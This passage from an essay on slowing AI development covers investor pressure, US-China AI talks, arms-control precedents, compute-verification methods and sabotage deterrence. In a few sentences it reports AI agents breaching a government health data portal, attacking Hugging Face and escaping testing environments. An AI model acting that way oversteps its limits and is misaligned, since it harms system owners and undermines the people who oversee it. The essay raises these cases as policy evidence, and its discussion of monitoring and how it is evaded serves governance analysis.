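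UA.News points out that Altman and Brockman do not explain what the government would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A cap that depends on goodwill would not restrain developers who refuse to join.

### Investors and share listings

Shareholders might punish a company for slowing down. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. The law firm Holland & Knight says that slowing development could raise questions about directors' duties to shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. That should make a pause easier to defend in court than it would be for an ordinary company.

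So far investors have not objected. On 19 November, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest share listing on record. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is poor evidence that investors liked the delay. They could have read about it in the prospectus a month earlier, and index funds had to buy the shares that day because Anthropic was joining a major stock index. At most, the rise shows that a six-week delay did not frighten investors, and a year without better models would be a much harder test.

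Profit-seeking investors do not rule out pacing in theory, since it is possible in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms care only about profit. Impatient investors are more of a problem. If the danger grows as AI gets further ahead of safety, a firm that heavily discounts the future will put less weight on the later, more dangerous years and be more inclined to race. Altman suggested in September that OpenAI might delay going public to focus on safety, which would at least postpone pressure from new shareholders.

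### Whether pacing protects incumbents

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would mainly benefit Anthropic and other large companies, because new firms could not afford to comply. It reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, or $200 million a year, which is more than most start-ups could spend in total. David Sacks had already accused Anthropic in 2025 of "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* traces the idea to the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually get the regulation that suits them.

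The evaluators may not be fully independent either. The American Conservative says METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation Karnofsky co-founded. He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Even so, a rival asked to slow down based on METR's evaluations could reasonably want a second evaluator without those connections.

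According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok replies that capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, whereas people are debating AI regulation openly and are mostly wary of the industry. The drafting of legislation has been less open. In October a bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked, and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it. One point in dispute was whether federal rules would override state laws. Amodei writes in his November essay that states should be free to go further in most areas and that obeying federal rules should not protect a company from being sued. A company looking only for protection would be unlikely to ask for either.

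The details of the law matter more than Anthropic's motives. If every developer had to pay for resident evaluators, small firms would suffer most. A rule that applied only above a high capability threshold would affect the few companies at the frontier and exempt start-ups with modest models. It could still help the leaders by making it harder for a well-funded newcomer to overtake them. That would reduce competition, but a limit on speed would have little effect if newcomers could ignore it. American law cannot bind developers in China, so they could undermine the limit in the same way.

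## Whether states can agree to slow down

A limit that covers developers in both the US and China needs the consent of both governments. In 2026 the two began official talks about the dangers of AI, but by early December they had not agreed to any limits on its development.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November. Their governments' accounts of the results overlap but do not match.

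| Meeting | US account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Mainly trade | Talks between the governments on AI |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for incidents | An "AI Dialogue" and a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans involved in all major military decisions | AI always under human control |

Trump's trip to Beijing was the first by an American president since 2017, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two countries had agreed to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments' accounts of the summit differed on other subjects too. The White House reported agreement on the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea, but Chinese statements did not confirm it, according to the Arms Control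 Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. This is a reason to be cautious about any promise that only one government reports.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, held the first session of the AI talks during trade negotiations on 20 to 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Xi then visited Washington, where the governments agreed to meet again in November and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". The White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", which is Trump's term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's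 wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government has said what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. This is realistic, since Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government's health data portals. Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, because it can't warn the other about incidents it doesn't know about.

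On 10 November, Bessent described the plans in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he had earlier suggested discussing AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Both governments face these dangers, so they can discuss them without either giving up an advantage. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next session was due on 27 November.

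Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting contains this agreement. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says that AI must always remain under human control but doesn't mention military decisions.

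Even if both presidents meant what Bessent said, they did not settle the hard part, which is whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, raises this question. Approving only the operation would let machines choose thousands of targets within it and do little about Scharre's fear that war will move too fast for people to control. The 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden covered only nuclear weapons, but it was clearer, because a decision to use them is rare and easy to identify.

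None of these promises limits the size of models, the computing power used to train them or how quickly developers release new ones, and a government could keep them all while doubling its spending on AI every year. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), from a German investor site, lists AI regulation, trade and Taiwan among the topics.

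### The competition that goes on

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls on AI chips. Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless they are American companies. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that the rule took effect on the day the presidents met, and that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

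The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. So Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side of the AI talks while his department tries to keep computing power from China. This need not be hypocrisy, since the US and the Soviet Union negotiated about missiles while building them. But his dual role makes it harder to convince Beijing that American safety proposals are not another way to hold China back.

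The US is trying to keep China behind without cutting it off completely. Nvidia's H200 remains the most advanced American AI chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence. Bessent says they have ordered few because China wants to build its own. Trump has suggested allowing sales of the newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best. China is also adding controls. From 29 December, its exporters will need permission to sell certain robots abroad, and it reportedly plans to restrict some AI products too.

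The American government gives two quite different reasons for refusing to slow down. Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and called the technology "almost completely good". Bessent's reason is that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says are being used in cyberattacks. The difference matters for diplomacy. If China offered convincing proof that it was holding back, that would answer much of Bessent's argument but hardly touch Trump's, because someone who expects AI to do almost nothing but good has no reason to want less of it from anyone. (Trump also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, so his position may be less firm than his speech.)

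Beijing talks more about control and wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. It supports safety, but not a slower pace. Gao Wen's view that development comes first fits the government's aim of using AI to raise productivity and support an ageing population. Chinese suspicion of American motives also makes an agreement harder. A slowdown proposed by the leading country would preserve its lead, whatever its reasons for proposing it.

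Divisions in American politics are another obstacle to an agreement. In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes an analyst who expects them to push for stricter chip controls. One Democrat, Representative Yassamin Ansari, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Chinese officials can't be sure which position will prevail, or whether the members of Trump's cabinet agree with one another. An economist quoted by CNA said the officials "don't really know who they can talk to".

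### What happened to earlier agreements

States have limited dangerous technologies before, with mixed results. These cases differ in what the states limited, how they could check compliance, and what a state could gain by cheating.

| Agreement | Limit | Means of checking | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946, never adopted | All dangerous nuclear work | International ownership and inspection | Enormous, since a few bombs could decide a war |
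| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests except underground | Fallout, satellites and other sensors | Small, since underground tests were legal |
| Missile agreements, 1972 | Missile defences and missile launchers | Satellites | Small, since both sides had thousands of warheads |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty, 1987 | All land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites and inspectors on site | Moderate, mainly in Europe and Asia |
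| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | Almost nothing | A secret weapon that others had given up |

The Baruch Plan is the closest precedent for what some people now want for AI. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear work, beginning with the uranium mines. The US would give up its bombs only once the system was running, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted the US to destroy its bombs first and discuss inspection later. Baruch's sequence would have required Soviet scientists to stop while the US still had a monopoly, while the Soviet sequence would have required the US to disarm without knowing what the Soviet Union was building. The Soviet Union abstained when the plan came to a vote that December, and tested its own bomb less than three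 years later.

An AI treaty would face the same dispute. A country that is ahead can offer to stop and keep the models it already has, while the other country opens its data centres to inspectors and stays behind. The Baruch Plan may have been hopeless anyway, because Stalin was already determined to have a bomb. But the Soviet Union objected partly to the plan's inspections, which were exceptionally strong on paper.

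The test ban succeeded because it left out the tests that the US and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to verify. Instruments outside a country could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, but at the time they could not reliably tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The US asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept at most three, so they banned tests everywhere except underground. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but both countries carried out more tests after it than before. China refused to sign and tested its first bomb in 1964.

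In 1972 the US and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of their long-range missile launchers, which satellites could count. But satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile, and engineers were learning to fit several into one. The US roughly doubled its long-range nuclear warheads during the 1970s without breaking the agreement. A limit on AI chips has the same weakness, because developers can learn to do more with each chip.

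Satellites did detect one large violation. In 1983 they detected a radar that the Soviet Union had been building for years at a site in Siberia where the companion treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The Soviet government eventually admitted the violation. The delay in detecting it hardly mattered, because one radar could not protect the country from thousands of American warheads.

Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the US and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles in under four years, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. No AI agreement will give inspectors that kind of access soon, but the treaty shows that even hostile governments can come to accept it. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the US withdrew after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile, which Russia denied.

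The Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of a ban without inspectors. As the Soviet Union signed it, the country was expanding its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to make vaccines and other medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed bad meat. Other countries learned how big the programme was only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992. The US had ended its own programme in 1969, but without inspections to confirm this, some Soviet scientists believed that it was cheating too.

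AI shares the worst features of this case. A data centre can serve customers or train a forbidden model, just as a laboratory can make vaccines or weapons. A state that cheated might also gain far more than the Soviet Union did, if superintelligence brings a decisive advantage. If rivals keep catching up within months, cheating is less tempting and an imperfect treaty could survive. Five cases can't establish a rule, but the treaties that worked best limited things that rivals could see from outside and that were of little use in small, hidden numbers.

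### How inspectors could check a limit on AI

Computing power is the easiest part of AI to count. Code and data are easy to copy and hide, but only a few factories can make the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of these chips, with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and later check that it was where its owner claimed.

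Suppose a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. A run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, would therefore need

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips

With cooling and other equipment, these would use about 40 megawatts, as much electricity as some 30,000 American homes. That is hard to hide.

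But the count would have to be very accurate. If a country had a million such chips and hid one in a hundred, it could complete the same run on the hidden chips in about 290 days. It might smuggle those chips in, or hold back some it bought before the count began. As China makes more of its own chips, foreign governments can also learn less from the sales records of Nvidia and TSMC. Export controls slow China down now, but they also encourage it to build its own chip industry, which may make a later treaty harder to check.

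Counting chips also misses *efficiency gains*, better methods that produce the same ability with less computing. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would need far fewer chips later:

| Years from now | Chips needed for 100 days | Electricity |
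|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 2 | 3,600 | 5 megawatts |
| 4 | 450 | 0.6 megawatts |
| 6 | 57 | 0.08 megawatts |

After six years the project would fit in a single room. The estimate is uncertain. At its slow end, the number of chips needed halves every 14 months, and the project would still need about 800 after six years. States could lower the treaty's threshold every year, but inspectors would then have to monitor smaller and smaller computers, including many that hospitals and universities use for harmless work. The treaty might also slow the efficiency gains, because researchers find many of them through large experiments that it would forbid, but nobody knows by how much.

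Satellite images can reveal large data centres, whose power lines and cooling equipment are visible from above. They can show roughly how much electricity a building could use, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A developer could also split one training run among several smaller buildings. Inspectors who visit only the sites a government declares can miss the rest. In the 1980s international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities while the country worked secretly on a bomb, and they learned the extent of that work only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

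To see what the chips are doing, somebody has to inspect the training itself. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model it is training.
2. The developer keeps a full record of how it trained the model.
3. Inspectors choose some chips at random and read the fingerprints.
4. They repeat short stretches of the training to check that the developer's record really produces those fingerprints.

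Sampling makes this practical. If a forbidden run used 1 per cent of the chips at a site, inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that was used in the run. However, the sample would not include undeclared chips. Inspectors would also learn little about what happens after training, when developers can make a finished model more capable by giving it better tools or more time to work on each problem. And the records would contain some of a developer's most valuable secrets, so Vaynman and Volpe's objection that AI inspections would expose too much applies most strongly here.

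No combination of these methods would catch every violation, but arms control has never required that. Paul Nitze, who negotiated for the US in the 1970s and 1980s, argued that a country needs to detect an important violation in time to respond to it. At present, counting chips and watching data centres could probably meet this standard for the largest training runs, which take months and occupy enormous buildings. A secret project would also need skilled researchers, any of whom might talk, as the Soviet scientist did in 1989. As training methods improve, the same inspections will catch less, so a limit on computing power would mostly give states more time, perhaps several years.

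### A treaty now, or a lead first

Some campaigners want a treaty that prohibits superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded and Soares leads, published a draft in 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the Californian threshold, and restrict research into more efficient methods. The restriction on research addresses the problem shown in the table above, but it is harder to accept. Inspectors can count chips, whereas governments would have to monitor what researchers read, write and say to each other to enforce limits on research.

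The usual objection is that China, or the US, would cheat. This objection is serious, but it is stronger against a permanent ban than against a pause of two or three years, during which efficiency gains would have less time to build up. Another objection is that a ban would delay medicines and other benefits. How much weight this deserves depends on how likely a disaster is. The moratorium model suggests that two governments worried enough about disaster could each prefer a pause out of self-interest, but so far neither the US nor China has said it is that worried.

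Others want the US to get further ahead and negotiate afterwards. Amodei's plan for pacing also depends on a lead. The best precedent for this approach is the 1987 missile treaty. NATO began deploying new missiles in Europe in 1983 while offering to remove them if the Soviet Union removed its own, and four years later both sides agreed to give theirs up. The Soviet Union had a new leader by then, Mikhail Gorbachev, who badly wanted to cut military spending, so the deployments may explain only part of the Soviet decision.

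The Baruch Plan is the precedent against relying on a large lead to secure an agreement. In 1946 the US was the only country with atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union responded by building its own as fast as it could. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that China remains close enough to the US in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. A larger lead might end that belief, but it might also frighten China into trying harder. Every month the US slows down would also use up a month of its lead. Qian found nobody in Washington who could say how large a lead would be enough, and without a threshold the government could always put off negotiating until it had a bigger lead.

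### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals may restrain each other without a treaty. If one state seemed about to gain control of a superintelligence, the others would have good reason to stop it. They could start with spying and hidden cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then move to open attacks, and finally bomb the data centres. Each state knows this, so none should dare to try for sole control. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think MAIM already describes the situation, and want governments to make it more stable by stating clearly what would provoke an attack and building data centres far from cities.

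Threatening sabotage has the great advantage of not requiring trust, since a state doesn't need its rival's permission to threaten a data centre. But the timing differs from nuclear deterrence. A country with nuclear-armed submarines can retaliate even after missiles have landed, so it doesn't need to act on a guess. Sabotage is useful only before the rival succeeds, and nobody knows how to recognise the last safe moment to act. A state that waits for proof may be too late, which gives it a reason to attack early on weak evidence.

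Sabotage also delays a project less than it seems to. If an attack destroys a training run, the developer can restart from a saved copy. If it destroys the data centre, the researchers still know how to train the model, and they will probably build the next data centre underground. Efficiency gains make sabotage even less effective, because a project that needs only a few hundred chips leaves very little to bomb. And because the US and China have nuclear weapons, their leaders might not believe that a rival would risk attacking their data centres, in which case the threat would not deter them.

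An accident could also be mistaken for an attack. If agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face got into a Chinese data centre and damaged a training run, Beijing would have to decide whether it was an accident or the first stage of an American attack. States that rely on threats of sabotage therefore need a quick and believable way to tell each other about accidents, so the incident channel matters more under deterrence than under a treaty.

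The threat of bombing could still push governments towards an agreement. If both expect that neither will be allowed to finish first, they have less to gain from racing, and a treaty would get them the same result without the bombing. But the threat works only if each side believes the other can see what it is doing. Deterrence therefore needs much of the same monitoring as a treaty, but lacks the cooperation that would make monitoring easier.

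### Incident notices and shared tests

Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, thinks the US and China will probably not limit AI development but could still make it safer. In The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, he suggests three measures and considers incident notices the most feasible. The two countries could also agree on how to test models, such as how to check that an agent can't escape its testing environment, and on what level of hacking ability is dangerous. The third measure is to make companies verify the identity of anyone who wants to use the most dangerous abilities.

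Open-weight models conflict with the last of these, because anyone can download and run them without the developer's knowledge. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Reddy notes that Chinese officials have discussed with the industry whether to restrict foreign access to the most advanced models. If they do, their aim may be to keep the technology from rivals rather than to make it safe, but the effect on misuse would be much the same.

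These measures don't slow AI development. A country can report every accident and still have more of them each year. The measures may also fail when they matter most. China suspended military communication with the US in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore it, but they used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Their defence officials held the first meeting of a new working group on crises in November 2026. An AI channel run through trade negotiators could stop being used just as easily in a dispute over chips.

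Small agreements have sometimes come before larger ones. In June 1963 the US and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line between their capitals, and less than two months later they signed the test ban. Both agreements followed from the Cuban missile crisis, which had badly frightened the two leaders, and the first did not cause the second. AI has not yet produced a scare on that scale, and waiting for one would be a poor plan because the scare might itself be the disaster that an agreement was meant to prevent.

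Incident notices and shared tests could still change what each government believes before that. The case for restraint depends on how much racing adds to the danger, and neither government has good evidence about this or any reason to trust the other's. Regular reports of agents escaping from tests in both countries would be harder to dismiss as propaganda than an American essay or a Chinese speech. If both sides used the same tests, they would also have a common measure to write into a later limit. The American companies still lack such a measure. Each government could begin by requiring its own developers to report serious incidents, without waiting for the other.
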